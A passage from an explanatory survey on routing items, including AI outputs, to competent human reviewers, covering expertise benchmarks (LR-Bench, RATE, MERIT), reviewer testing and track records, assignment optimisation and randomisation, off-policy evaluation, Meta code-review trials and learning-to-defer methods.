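These tests compare two papers for one reviewer, but a router usually has one item and needs to compare two reviewers. Comparing reviewers is harder to test with self-ratings, because one person may answer 4 where another with the same expertise answers 3.

### When similar papers don't mean expertise

Liu and colleagues collected newer data that allows both comparisons. Their benchmark, LR-Bench, uses AI papers from 2024 and 2025. For each paper, they searched a large collection for similar papers and emailed their authors, asking them to read the benchmark paper's title and abstract and rate how well they knew the topic. After cleaning the data, they had 1,055 ratings on a five-point scale. A 4 meant the person could reproduce the method and judge its technical details, and a 3 meant they worked in a related field but not on this kind of problem.

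Only 449 of the ratings, about 43%, were 4 or 5, and 29% were 1 or 2. Everyone who answered had co-authored at least one paper similar to the one they were rating, so this is roughly what a router would get if it pooled by maximum and accepted anyone above a fairly lenient threshold. A stricter threshold would presumably yield a larger share of experts. But people who felt they knew the topic may have been more willing to reply, in which case the true share is lower than 43%.

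RATE ordered pairs from LR-Bench and the gold-standard dataset more accurately than older methods did, averaging 77.4% correct compared with 71.5% for TF-IDF. Liu and colleagues also had five graduate students compare the top three reviewers each method suggested for 100 papers. When comparing RATE with TF-IDF, the students preferred RATE's suggestions in 42% of cases and TF-IDF's in 8%, and called the other half ties.

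### Listing the expertise an item needs

An affinity score combines all overlap between a reviewer and a paper into one number, whether or not the overlap matters. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on instruction-following benchmarks. A benchmark specialist and an optimisation specialist might both get high scores, but the optimisation specialist is better able to judge the main contribution.

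MERIT starts by having a language model read a paper's title, abstract and introduction and write a rubric of three to six kinds of expertise a reviewer would need. One or two are "core", with a weight of 5, and the rest are "secondary", with a weight of 3 or 4. As an example for the model, the researchers wrote a rubric for Search-R1, a paper about training language models to use a search engine while they reason.

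| Expertise | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for language models | Core | 5 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Core | 5 |
| Language models that use tools | Secondary | 4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Secondary | 3 |

A second model, the assessor, decides whether a person is suitable. It receives the paper and the person's publications but not the rubric, so it must identify the expertise the paper requires, cite publications as evidence for each part, and then give a verdict. A reviewer counts as suitable if they have at least one kind of core expertise and at least one other kind, core or secondary. For Search-R1, someone who has published on reinforcement learning for language models and on tool use would qualify, but someone who has published only on tool use and reasoning would not.

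During training, another language model compares the assessor's analysis with the rubric and gives it a reward:

reward = consistency × (weight of the criteria addressed ÷ total weight)

Consistency is 1 if the verdict follows from the evidence under the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The Search-R1 weights add to 17. If the assessor discusses everything except tool use and reaches a consistent verdict, its reward is 13/17, or 0.76. If it finds no core expertise but calls the person suitable, its reward is 0. It also earns credit for noting that the person has no relevant publications on a criterion, so it can get full marks for a well-argued rejection.

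This reward measures only how carefully the assessor applies the rule. Yang and colleagues later tested whether the rule picks good reviewers, using 610 pairs of papers and reviewers from LR-Bench and treating anyone with a self-rating of 4 or 5 as suitable. The first column below can be calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Share accepted | Accepted reviewers who were suitable (precision) | Suitable reviewers accepted (recall) | Accuracy |
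|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, asked directly | 79% | 50.5% | 95.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, told to list the expertise first | 62% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 67.9% |
| MERIT's assessor | 55% | 62.1% | 81.9% | 71.6% |

When the researchers simply asked Qwen3.5-Plus, a general-purpose language model, whether each person was qualified, it accepted nearly everyone who was suitable and two-thirds of those who were not. It was right only slightly more often than rejecting every candidate would have been (58.4%). Much of the improvement over this result came from having the model list the required expertise before deciding, which needed no training. MERIT's assessor did better still with a much smaller model, but 38% of the people it accepted had rated themselves 3 or lower.

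Running the assessor on every possible pair would cost too much at a large conference, so Yang and colleagues used its outputs to train a faster embedding model, MERIT. Across three sets of comparisons, MERIT ordered an average of 77.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.9% for RATE and 70.0% for TF-IDF. When choosing between two reviewers for the same paper, as a router must, MERIT and RATE tied at 75.0%, with TF-IDF at 66.2%. That part of the test had only about 150 pairs, so the lead over TF-IDF amounts to 13 pairs.

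Two general-purpose language models that scored each reviewer from 1 to 5 averaged only about 60% on the same comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that these models can identify clearly unsuitable reviewers but rank plausible ones poorly. Part of the explanation may simply be ties, which don't count as correct answers. With only five possible scores, the models must often have given both candidates the same one.

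The assessor's mistakes show how hard it is to infer competence from titles. It accepted someone for a paper on estimating treatment effects partly because that person had written about "counterfactual explanations", a term that sounds relevant but in that person's field refers to a way of explaining a model's predictions. It also rejected an expert on editing images with diffusion models because the paper used video diffusion models, although most of the skills carry over.

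### Reviewers with few or no publications

All these systems assume that reviewers have published papers. Many people who could judge AI output have not, including most nurses, electricians and working software engineers. Liu and colleagues warn that RATE may be less reliable for people with few publications, and someone with none has no profile. If a router treats an empty profile as a score of zero, it will never choose an experienced nurse over a doctor who once co-authored a paper on wound care.

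Documents other than papers might also show what a reviewer knows. For a software engineer, the code they have written or reviewed may be better evidence than a paper. *A Dataset for Expert Reviewer Recommendation* (2025) is based on Internet specification documents, so this kind of matching can at least be tried outside academic publishing. It may not need much text, since scores in tests by Stelmakh and colleagues stopped improving once a profile contained about eight papers.

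For people who write little in their work, a record of the cases they handle could be more useful than a list of publications. Regular practice may partly explain the dermatopathologists' advantage in the skin-lesion study. A hospital could count how many patients on blood thinners each pharmacist has dealt with in the past year. Like a list of publications, this count would measure practice rather than skill.

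### What self-ratings leave out

The first section defined expertise as the probability of a correct verdict on a particular item. The gold-standard dataset and LR-Bench record what people believe about their own expertise and contain no verdicts, so a perfect score on them would show only that an algorithm can predict those beliefs.

People's beliefs about their own expertise are probably worth something. The medical studies found that confidence in a particular diagnosis was a poor guide on difficult cases, but whether someone has the background to review a paper is a different question. People usually know whether they have worked on a topic, though they may be much worse at knowing how many errors they would catch.

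Suppose that when two people's self-ratings differ, the person with the higher rating is the better judge 80% of the time. An algorithm that picks the person with the higher self-rating 75% of the time, as MERIT and RATE did, would then pick the better judge 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. The 80% is invented, since none of these studies measured it. Whatever the true figure is, the benchmark results probably overstate how often the algorithms would find the better judge.

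Reviewers may also rate their own expertise differently when the rating has consequences for them. The researchers who rated themselves for these datasets gained nothing by exaggerating, whereas a freelancer paid per review loses work by admitting ignorance.

### When the topic differs from the skill

Affinity scores mostly measure what a text is about, but finding its error may require skill from another field. The dosing recommendation in the first section is full of medical terms, so almost any text-matching system would send it to a pharmacist, even though its weak point was statistical.

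In *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*, Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers (2022) surveyed 180 authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewers) in natural language processing. On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents rated the importance of a reviewer having worked on the same task at 3.95 and having used the same method at 3.72. They rated a high affinity score lowest, at 1.99, although they know the most about how such scores work. Some reviewers also complained of being assigned papers whose methods didn't match their own.

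A MERIT-style rubric should help here because it can list methods separately from topics. For the dosing recommendation, it might list anticoagulant dosing and causal inference from patient records as core criteria and kidney disease as a secondary one. But MERIT's decision rule would still accept the pharmacist, who meets one core criterion and one secondary one. Yang and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, telling the assessor that interdisciplinary papers often need a panel of different experts, so no single reviewer has to cover everything. That is reasonable at a conference where several people review each paper. A pipeline that sends each output to one person would need a stricter rule, such as requiring that person to meet every core criterion, or adding a second reviewer when nobody does.

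The rubric can also be incomplete. Five graduate students checked 405 rubric items from MERIT and approved 89.6% by majority vote. They judged whether each item belonged on the list but not whether any were missing. Omissions may matter more for AI output than for conference papers, because a model can make a mistake in a part of its answer that nobody thought to check, such as a unit conversion in an otherwise sound legal argument.

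### Test items with known answers

The most direct way to estimate how often someone gives correct verdicts is to have them judge outputs that are already known to be right or wrong. The radiology study in the previous section did essentially this and found large differences between three people with the same specialty.

The pipeline should score reviewers separately on correct and faulty outputs, so that nobody can do well by approving everything. Nurses and professors can take the same test, and the results don't depend on how people rate their own expertise. The test can also target a particular skill, for example by using medical recommendations whose only flaws are statistical.

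The main drawback of testing reviewers is the number of items it takes. A reviewer who gets 16 out of 20 right has scored 80%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Large differences between reviewers are easier to detect. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and another 60%, the better one will score higher on a 20-item test about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 75% if the weaker reviewer is right 80% of the time. Testing every reviewer in every narrow field would take more time than most organisations have, so tests make most sense for broad skills that many items require or for fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

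The answers to the test items also have to be right, and even experts can get them wrong, as the TheoPhysEval specialists did. Planted errors may also be easier to find than those a strong model makes by itself, in which case the test would overstate everyone's accuracy. Reviewers might take more care if they can tell which items are tests, so it helps to mix them into ordinary work.

### Track records

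A pipeline can also estimate competence from reviewers' past verdicts, once later evidence shows which were correct. This takes less extra work than a test because the reviewers are judging items anyway, and it measures them on real items. Conferences make little use of such records. Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers found that area chairs considered notes on a reviewer's history useful, but many had never received any.

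Track records can mislead if reviewers handle different cases. Suppose a specialist is right on 95% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones, and a generalist is right on 93% and 70%. The specialist is better at both, but if 80% of the specialist's cases are hard and only 10% of the generalist's are, the specialist will be right 87% of the time overall and the generalist about 91%. A router that used those overall figures would send hard cases to the generalist. Comparing reviewers only on cases of similar difficulty avoids this, but someone then has to estimate the difficulty.

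Later evidence is also incomplete in a way that favours strict reviewers. If a reviewer approves a faulty output, someone may eventually notice the harm, but if a reviewer rejects a correct one, nobody uses it and the mistake may never come to light. A router's records also cover only the kinds of question it has sent each reviewer, so a pharmacist who is good at statistics will never show it if the router sends every statistical question to someone else.

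Because each kind of evidence is weak in a different way, it makes sense to combine them. One simple method treats the affinity score, or a job title, as if it were a small number of past results:

estimated accuracy = (a × m + correct verdicts) ÷ (m + verdicts checked)

Here a is the accuracy predicted from the affinity score, and m is the number of checked verdicts that this prediction counts as. Suppose people with similar scores are right 80% of the time, and the pipeline counts this as 10 verdicts. A new reviewer's estimate starts at 80%. If they get 12 of their first 20 checked items right, the estimate falls to 67%, and after 120 out of 200 it is 61%, close to their actual record of 60%. Models that learn when to defer to which expert can make a similar adjustment for many kinds of item at once.

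Choosing a and m well requires knowing how well affinity scores predict accuracy. An organisation could measure this by giving the same test items to reviewers with high and low scores. If the two groups are about equally accurate, m should be close to zero, and the router would work better using only tests and track records.

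## Assigning scarce experts and testing the assignment rule

The best reviewer for one item may also be the best for fifty others, so knowing who could judge an item well doesn't settle who should review it. This problem is now acute at conferences. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing and a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives about 800 for the 2025 and 2026 conferences. This almost certainly means 800 each, since the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after similar conferences had grown by 50% and 66%. The programme committee has 99 members. Even if only one member handled each paper, members would average about 17 papers each, compared with eight at the old volume.

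The organisers blame AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and have limited each author to five submissions. Machine-learning conferences are larger still. Submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICML had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, according to Dudík (2026), *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. At three to five reviews per paper, each reviewer would have to review four to seven papers. Some work now gets no review. Turner (2026), *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, quotes a letter from a journal that turned down a paper unread because its "reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions.

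### Maximising the total score

Large conferences treat assignment as an optimisation problem. In the standard version, which Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, write out in full, S(r,p) is the affinity score of reviewer r for paper p. Z(r,p) is 1 if that reviewer gets that paper and 0 if not. The organisers choose the values of Z that

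maximise Σ S(r,p) × Z(r,p)

subject to three constraints:

- each paper gets exactly ℓ reviews, so Σ Z(r,p) over all reviewers equals ℓ
- no reviewer gets more than k papers, so Σ Z(r,p) over all papers is at most k
- Z(r,p) = 0 wherever the reviewer has a conflict of interest, such as having written the paper

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Linear programs can return fractions, such as 0.4 of a reviewer, but the structure of the constraints here guarantees a best solution made only of zeros and ones. Organisers can therefore solve the easier version that allows fractions and still get a usable assignment. No solution exists if the papers need more reviews in total than the reviewers have time for.

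A small example shows what maximising the total can do. Two items each need one review, and two reviewers each have time for one item.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Assigning A to reviewer 1 and B to reviewer 2 gives a total score of 1.1, while the opposite assignment gives 1.0. Maximising the total therefore leaves B with a reviewer who scores 0.2 on it. Reviewer 1 is the better match for both items, but the advantage is larger on A (0.4) than on B (0.3).

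Affinity scores aren't probabilities of a correct verdict. If they were, this assignment would be the right choice, since it would yield 1.1 correct verdicts on average instead of 1.0. But suppose an organisation checked past verdicts and found that reviewers who score 0.9 are right 90% of the time, those who score 0.5 are right 85% of the time, and those who score 0.2 are right 60% of the time. The first assignment would then yield 1.5 correct verdicts on average and the second 1.7. An organisation that can estimate accuracy from test items and track records should convert its scores into accuracies before choosing the assignment with the highest total.

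Conference organisers also have all the papers before they assign any, whereas AI outputs usually arrive one at a time. A router that gives each output to the best available reviewer will waste scarce experts. If B arrives first, the router assigns it to reviewer 1, which leaves only reviewer 2 for A.

One remedy from linear programming is to set a penalty for using each reviewer's time and subtract it from that reviewer's scores. With a penalty of 0.35 for reviewer 1 and none for reviewer 2, item B scores 0.15 with reviewer 1 and 0.2 with reviewer 2, so it goes to reviewer 2. Item A scores 0.55 and 0.5, so it goes to reviewer 1. Any penalty between 0.3 and 0.4 for reviewer 1 gives the assignment with the highest total score, whichever item comes first. A pipeline could set penalties from recent caseloads and raise a reviewer's penalty when their queue grows.

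### Protecting the worst-matched item

Some assignment methods are based on the lowest score instead of the total. *Into the Unknown* (Cousins, Payan and Zick, 2023) mentions existing systems that maximise the lowest value for any single paper or group of papers. In the example, the lowest score is 0.2 under the first assignment and 0.5 under the second, so this rule selects the second, although its total is 0.1 lower.

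If the pool also contains an item that scores 0.1 with every reviewer, the lowest score is 0.1 whatever the router does, and the rule alone gives no basis for choosing who gets the other items. One fix is to maximise the lowest score first, then the second lowest, and so on. Another is to remove that item from the pool and look for a reviewer elsewhere.

Organisers can also maximise the total but require every match to reach a minimum score. A minimum of 0.2 allows the first assignment in the example, and a minimum of 0.4 forces the second. No assignment meets a minimum of 0.6, so the organisation learns that it needs another reviewer.

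Saveski and colleagues also list envy-freeness as an option, which means that no paper would score higher with another paper's reviewers. No assignment in the example meets this condition, because whichever item goes to reviewer 2 would score higher with reviewer 1. When one expert is better than everyone else at everything, only weaker versions of the condition can be met.

Conference assignments should be fair because each author deserves a competent reading. When people review an AI system's answers, they owe that reading to the person who relies on the answer, not to the system. A hospital that maximised its total score might match hundreds of cardiology questions well and leave a few dermatology questions with poor reviewers, and the average would not show it. Setting a minimum match quality for each field would prevent this. If the verdicts are used only to evaluate the AI system, and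 all errors matter equally, maximising expected accuracy makes more sense.

### When the scores are uncertain

All of these rules take the scores as given, although many scores are inaccurate and some are missing. Cousins and colleagues note that almost 40% of the scores from the Toronto system were missing at AAAI 2021, a large AI conference. Bids don't reliably make up for missing scores, since 5% to 15% of papers at major AI conferences attract fewer than three positive bids.

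Their solution replaces each set of scores with a range of plausible scores, which they call an uncertainty set, and chooses the assignment whose total is highest in the worst case within that range. Suppose one candidate scores 0.7 based on two papers, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.0, and another scores 0.6 based on thirty, with a range of 0.55 to 0.65. The ordinary method picks the first candidate, while the cautious method picks the second, whose lowest plausible score is 0.55 rather than 0.4.

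The result depends on the shape of the set. If each score has its own range, organisers find the best cautious assignment by running the ordinary method on the lowest value in each range. This is too pessimistic, because all the scores are very unlikely to be at their lowest at once. If organisers instead limit the total error across all pairs and treat every pair as equally uncertain, the worst case lowers the total score of every possible assignment by the same amount, so the cautious method chooses the same assignment as the ordinary one.

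Cautious assignment matters only when some scores are more uncertain than others, and it is most realistic when the total error is also limited. Finding the exact best assignment is computationally intractable for general uncertainty sets, so Cousins and colleagues developed an approximate method.

In AI review, a cautious router would tend to avoid people such as an experienced nurse with no publications, because the plausible range of the nurse's score is wide. The router can narrow that range only by sending such people some work while their scores are still uncertain.

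### Randomising the assignment

Some conferences already have a random element in their assignments. Steven Jecmen and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 to limit collusion between reviewers and authors. The organisers choose a number q, and no reviewer can have more than a probability q of receiving any particular paper. The linear program stays almost the same, except that it chooses probabilities:

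0 ≤ P(r gets p) ≤ q

A second step draws an assignment with those probabilities, while still giving each paper the right number of reviews and keeping everyone within their limits. With q = 1, the method is the same as ordinary assignment. OpenReview has offered the randomized method since 2021.

In the two-by-two example, a cap of 0.6 would produce the assignment worth 1.1 with probability 0.6 and the one worth 1.0 with probability 0.4. The expected total is 1.06, about 4% below the maximum, but the organisers sometimes see how well reviewer 2 handles item A.

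### Estimating what another rule would have done

A fixed rule produces only its own reviews, so nobody can tell from them whether a different rule would have been better. Running both rules as an experiment costs reviewers' time. Saveski and colleagues realised that randomised assignments already contain much of the information, because they include some pairs that another rule would have chosen. As long as the organisers know the probability of each pair, they can reweight the reviews they have:

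estimated quality under new rule = (1 ÷ N) × Σ Yᵢ × (new probability of pair i ÷ old probability of pair i)

N is the number of reviews, and Yᵢ is the quality of the review from pair i. The weights correct for the old rule choosing some pairs too rarely and others too often. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and using one rule's data to judge another is called off-policy evaluation.

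Suppose each of 100 papers can go either to the reviewer with the most similar publications or to the one who bid for it most eagerly. The new rule would rely more on publications.

| Reviewer | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Reviews | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar publications | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Most eager bidder | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 60 | 3.5 |

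The average quality of the actual reviews is 3.7. The estimate for the new rule is (40 × 4.0 × 2 + 60 × 3.5 × 1/3) ÷ 100, or 3.9. In a case this simple, averaging within the two groups gives the same answer, but the weights are needed when the probabilities differ from paper to paper, as they do at a real conference. Reweighting also makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Because 40 of the reviews carry most of the weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 60 reviews under the new rule.

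The method breaks down for pairs that the old rule could never have produced, since the formula would divide by zero. One can instead calculate the average twice, assuming the worst and then the best about those pairs. Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 5, the new rule assigns a tenth of the papers to such pairs, and the estimated average for the other nine-tenths is 3.9. The missing tenth could add anything from 0 to 0.5 to the overall average, which must lie between 3.51 and 4.01. These limits, called Manski bounds, are safe but often too wide to be useful. In this example, the old rule's average of 3.7 falls between them, so we can't tell which rule is better.

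Saveski and colleagues used two assumptions to narrow the bounds. They first assumed monotonicity, meaning that if one reviewer-paper pair scores at least as high as another on bids, text similarity and subject match, its review is at least as good. Among the pairs they could compare, this held for self-rated expertise about 80% of the time at a workshop and 76% at AAAI.

The second assumption, smoothness, is that pairs with nearly the same scores produce reviews of nearly the same quality. In one version for AAAI, a difference of 0.1 in a single score could change quality by at most one point. Most of the missing pairs had scores very close to those of a pair that had produced a review, so even this loose limit narrowed the bounds considerably.

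### What the randomised conferences found

The smaller of their two datasets came from a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, a set of techniques for analysing data without exposing individuals. It had 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5. Each paper received three reviews. The organisers had computed the score as

score = w × text similarity + (1 − w) × bid

with w = 0.5, where bids ran from −1 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". Weights from 0 to 0.75 would have produced similar assignments with similar results. Weights between 0.75 and 0.9 would have produced a significant improvement in the reviewers' average expertise, which was clear even from the Manski bounds. Above 0.9, the assignments would have differed so much from the real ones that the bounds became wide.

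The larger dataset came from AAAI 2022, where the organisers assigned each of 8,450 papers to one of 3,145 senior reviewers, with a cap of 0.52. Each reviewer took at most three or four papers, so the assignment used somewhere between two-thirds and nine-tenths of their total capacity. The score combined text similarity with the match between subject areas, and then adjusted the result for the bid:

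score = (w × text similarity + (1 − w) × subject match)^(1 ÷ bid)

Here w was 0.75, and bids ranged from 0.05 for "not willing" to 4 for "eager". A missing bid counted as 1. If the part in brackets is 0.5, an eager bid raises the score to 0.84, and an unwilling one lowers it to about one in a million.

The Manski bounds were too wide to help with the weights at AAAI, so the conclusions depend on the extra assumptions. Under all the other methods, a low weight on text similarity (w) would have reduced reviewers' expertise, most clearly when w was 0.25 or less. Raising w above 0.75 might have increased expertise slightly, but the results differed between methods. Giving positive bids more influence might also have increased it slightly, so the AAAI results support using text similarity but don't show that bids are useless.

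Randomisation did little to reduce average expertise at either venue. At the workshop, expertise would have been about the same under most caps between 0.5 and 1, with a small rise around 0.75. At AAAI, caps of 0.6 or more would have given slightly higher expertise than caps between 0.4 and 0.6. To check that their methods could detect a difference, Saveski and colleagues also tested rules designed to select poorly matched reviewers, and the methods distinguished these from good rules.

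Randomising may have done little harm because affinity scores, which did poorly on the hard pairs in the gold-standard dataset, are too imprecise to separate a paper's best reviewer from the next best. If two candidates are about equally good, drawing lots between them does no harm. The harm could be much greater in a hospital where only one person understands a particular drug. A router could limit this harm by randomising only among reviewers with similar estimated accuracy, though this would provide less evidence about very different assignment rules.

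Review quality was again self-reported in both datasets. After each review, reviewers rated their expertise on the paper and their confidence in the review, and the two ratings gave similar results. Nobody checked whether the reviews were correct, so putting more weight on text similarity could raise the ratings without making any verdict more accurate.

The formula does not require self-ratings, however. A pipeline that checks some of its verdicts later could set Y to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and so estimate the accuracy of a router it has never used. Estimating an accuracy of around 85% to within two percentage points would take about 1,200 checked verdicts from the new router, or about 2,000 from the old router if the weights were as uneven as those in the example.

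The pipeline would also have to monitor reviewer fatigue. The method assumes that the quality of a review doesn't depend on the reviewer's other work. A new rule that sent every hard case to the same specialist could violate that assumption, and the effect wouldn't show up in the old data because the specialist was never that busy when they were collected.

### Randomised trials in software code review

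Software companies have run experiments on live reviewer recommendations. At most of them, another developer must review each code change before it goes into use, and software suggests reviewers. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised trials at Meta. A developer who submits a change there sees up to five recommended reviewers and can pick one or name someone else.

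The first trial compared two recommenders on 82,000 changes in 2022. The old one relied heavily on who had last edited the changed lines, so it kept suggesting people who had since moved to other projects. It was also slow, so authors had often chosen a reviewer before the suggestions appeared. The new one used records of past reviewing that it could look up quickly.

| | Old recommender | New recommender |
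|---|---|---|
| First suggestion took part in the review | 43.4% | 52.5% |
| One of the first three took part | 59.1% | 73.2% |
| Time within which 90% of suggestions appeared | 4.43 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Changes that received suggestions | 38,247 | 41,692 |
| Changes where the author clicked a suggestion | 6,420 | 8,179 |

Clicks rose by 27%, partly because more changes received suggestions. As a share of the changes with suggestions, clicks rose from 16.8% to 19.6%. Reviews took as long as before, and reviewers spent about as much time reading each change.

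The first two rows, which Rigby and colleagues call accuracy, measure whether a suggested person commented or acted on the change, not whether that person's judgment was right. The new recommender's most important inputs were how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes (34%) and how many reviews the candidate had been assigned (31%). Having worked on the same files counted for only 5%. The recommender therefore mostly predicted who usually reviews a colleague's work. That helps get reviews done, but the usual reviewer isn't necessarily the person most likely to find a bug.

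In the second trial, with 28,000 authors, the company tried to spread the work more evenly by dividing each candidate's score by a penalty for being busy:

adjusted score = score ÷ e^(0.1 × recent workload)

A candidate with a score of 0.9 and a workload of 5 would drop to 0.55, below an idle colleague with a score of 0.6. This adjustment favors a busy expert only when the expert's advantage is large. The recommender reordered only the five best candidates, so it couldn't promote someone merely for being idle.

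The results of the live trial were very different from those of the researchers' earlier test of the idea on 1.2 million past reviews, which checked how often the reordered list matched the people who had done the reviews.

| Effect on the first suggestion | Test on past reviews | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the review | −21 points | −5 points |
| Workload | −73% | −18% |

The difference arose because authors could ignore the suggestions. When the first name on the list was an unsuitable reviewer who had time to spare, authors looked further down, and the share who picked the first name fell from 30% to 20%. The test on past reviews treated the original choice of reviewer as correct and could not capture how people would react to a new list. Off-policy evaluation addresses the first problem by measuring the quality of each review, but it still cannot capture people's reactions.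 If hospital staff can overrule a router, its effect will depend on when they do so, which only a live trial will show.

Balancing the workload did not make reviews faster at Meta, but Rigby and colleagues still adopted their system because it took some work away from the busiest people. Microsoft had reported improvements of 14–21% from a similar system, while Ericsson abandoned its own after finding no benefit in 47 changes.

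The third trial had the clearest benefit. Authors at Meta often request a review from a whole team, which lets every member assume that someone else will do it. For half of 12,500 authors, the system also picked one of the three best candidates at random and assigned the review to that person by name. Their changes spent 11.6% less time in review, with no sign that reviewers were rushing. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, although one developer had worried that the new assignments would delay other work. A pipeline that sends AI outputs to "the cardiology team" may lose time in the same way.

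None of the three trials measured how many faults the reviewers caught. The random choice among three candidates would make this fairly easy to study, because each has a one-in-three chance of getting the review. If the company recorded which approved changes later caused failures, it could compare its first-ranked and third-ranked reviewers on real work and find out whether the ranking predicts the quality of their verdicts.

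## Letting a model decide whether and whom to ask

The assignment rules in the previous section send every item to a person. Often an AI system could give the verdict itself, and an expert's time would be better spent on something else. Learning to defer means training a model to decide, for each item, whether to answer itself or hand the item to a particular expert.

The idea grew out of systems that declined to answer when they were unsure. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trace these systems to 1957 and note that they either penalized every refusal equally or set no explicit penalty. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues took the expert's accuracy into account, since there is little point in handing a case to someone who will do worse than the model. Later work let the model choose among several experts.

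### Accuracy minus cost

Such a system has a model that can answer, a routing function that picks either the model or one of the experts, and a cost for each expert. Mao and colleagues suggest a cost with one part for the expert's errors and another for using the expert at all. If an error counts as 1, the best choice for an item is whoever has the highest

score = probability of being right − cost of asking

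The penalty for asking an expert has to be in the same unit as errors. A penalty of 0.02 means the organisation would accept two extra errors in 100 cases to avoid asking the expert about all 100.

| | Probability of being right | Cost of asking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Generalist | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Specialist | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The specialist is the most accurate, but beats the generalist by only 0.08 at an extra cost of 0.10, so the router should ask the generalist. If an error on this item would do twice the usual harm, accuracy counts double while the cost of asking stays the same:

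score = stake × probability of being right − cost of asking

With a stake of 2, the model scores 1.60, the generalist 1.68 and the specialist 1.74, so the specialist is now the best choice. The same is true at any stake above 1.25, and the model should answer alone at any stake below 0.4.

The rule treats each item separately, so it doesn't account for how many other items are waiting for the same specialist. An organisation can correct for this by using the penalty on a busy reviewer's time, described in the previous section, as the cost of asking.

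### How the router learns

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the router learns them from past items for which the organisation has both the correct answer and each expert's answer. Training it to minimise the total cost on those items directly is difficult. A neural network is trained through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that improves the result. A tiny adjustment to a router usually changes none of its decisions, so the total cost stays the same and gives no direction for the next adjustment. When a decision does flip, the cost jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that minimising the cost directly is computationally intractable for most kinds of router.

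Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise. In one common version, the model gives a share to every possible answer and every expert. The shares add up to 1, and the largest one determines what happens. The loss for an item is

loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − Σⱼ (1 − cost of expert j) × log(share of expert j)

where an expert's cost includes 1 for a wrong answer. Training therefore raises the share of the correct answer and of every expert who got the item right, and these compete because the total is fixed.

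Suppose the item in the example is a yes-or-no question. Over many such items, the average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to 0.80 for the likelier answer, 0.20 for the other answer, 0.83 for the generalist and 0.81 for the specialist. The shares are then 0.303, 0.076, 0.314 and 0.307. The generalist has the largest share, as the ideal rule requires.

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it always leads to the best possible decisions. This guarantee assumes that the router could represent any rule, but a real router is a network whose size and design limit the rules it can represent. The 2025 paper is about what researchers can still guarantee under that restriction.

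One of its guarantees applies when a perfect router is possible. Suppose a pharmacist is always right about doses, a statistician is always right about statistics, and even a simple router could tell the two kinds of question apart. Earlier surrogates for several experts, including the one above, could still produce a router that sends some questions to the wrong person, however much data it has. Mao and colleagues proved that their new family of surrogates finds a perfect router whenever the kind of router being trained includes one. One change was to replace the logarithm, whose penalty grows without limit as the share approaches zero, with a penalty that has a ceiling.

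For one member of the family, they also proved a bound on how far a router's actual loss can be from the best achievable, given how far its surrogate loss is from the minimum. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact minimum. They obtained similar results for the case where the model is already trained and fixed and only the router learns, which would usually be the situation of an organisation that buys its AI model from another company. With more than two experts, these results need extra assumptions.

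Even when the training objective is a consistent surrogate, the router can still choose badly if the training answers are wrong or the reviewers later behave differently.

### Fewer expert answers, and new experts

The standard training method requires every expert to answer every training item. With 10,000 items and five experts, that means collecting 50,000 answers, which uses a lot of the expert time the system is meant to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that asks at most one expert about each item.

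Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate routers that still fit the data. For each new item, it picks an expert at random and measures how much the candidates disagree about how suitable that expert is. The more they disagree, the more likely the algorithm is to ask that expert. It then divides each answer's weight by the probability of having asked for it, as in the off-policy estimates in the previous section, and drops candidates that do clearly worse than the best one.

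In experiments, this method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert answers, and the reduction was larger with more experts. In favourable conditions, the number of answers needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, so a hundred times as many items would need about ten times as many answers. But the method reduces only the number of expert answers needed, because DeSalvo and colleagues assume that the correct answer to every training item is already available.

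An ordinary router trained on particular people would also need retraining when the staff changes. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a shortage. The paper's system instead takes a small set of the newcomer's past decisions, along with the correct answers, as an extra input. One version gives more weight to past decisions on cases that resemble the current one, so a record on chest X-rays counts for more when the case is a chest X-ray.

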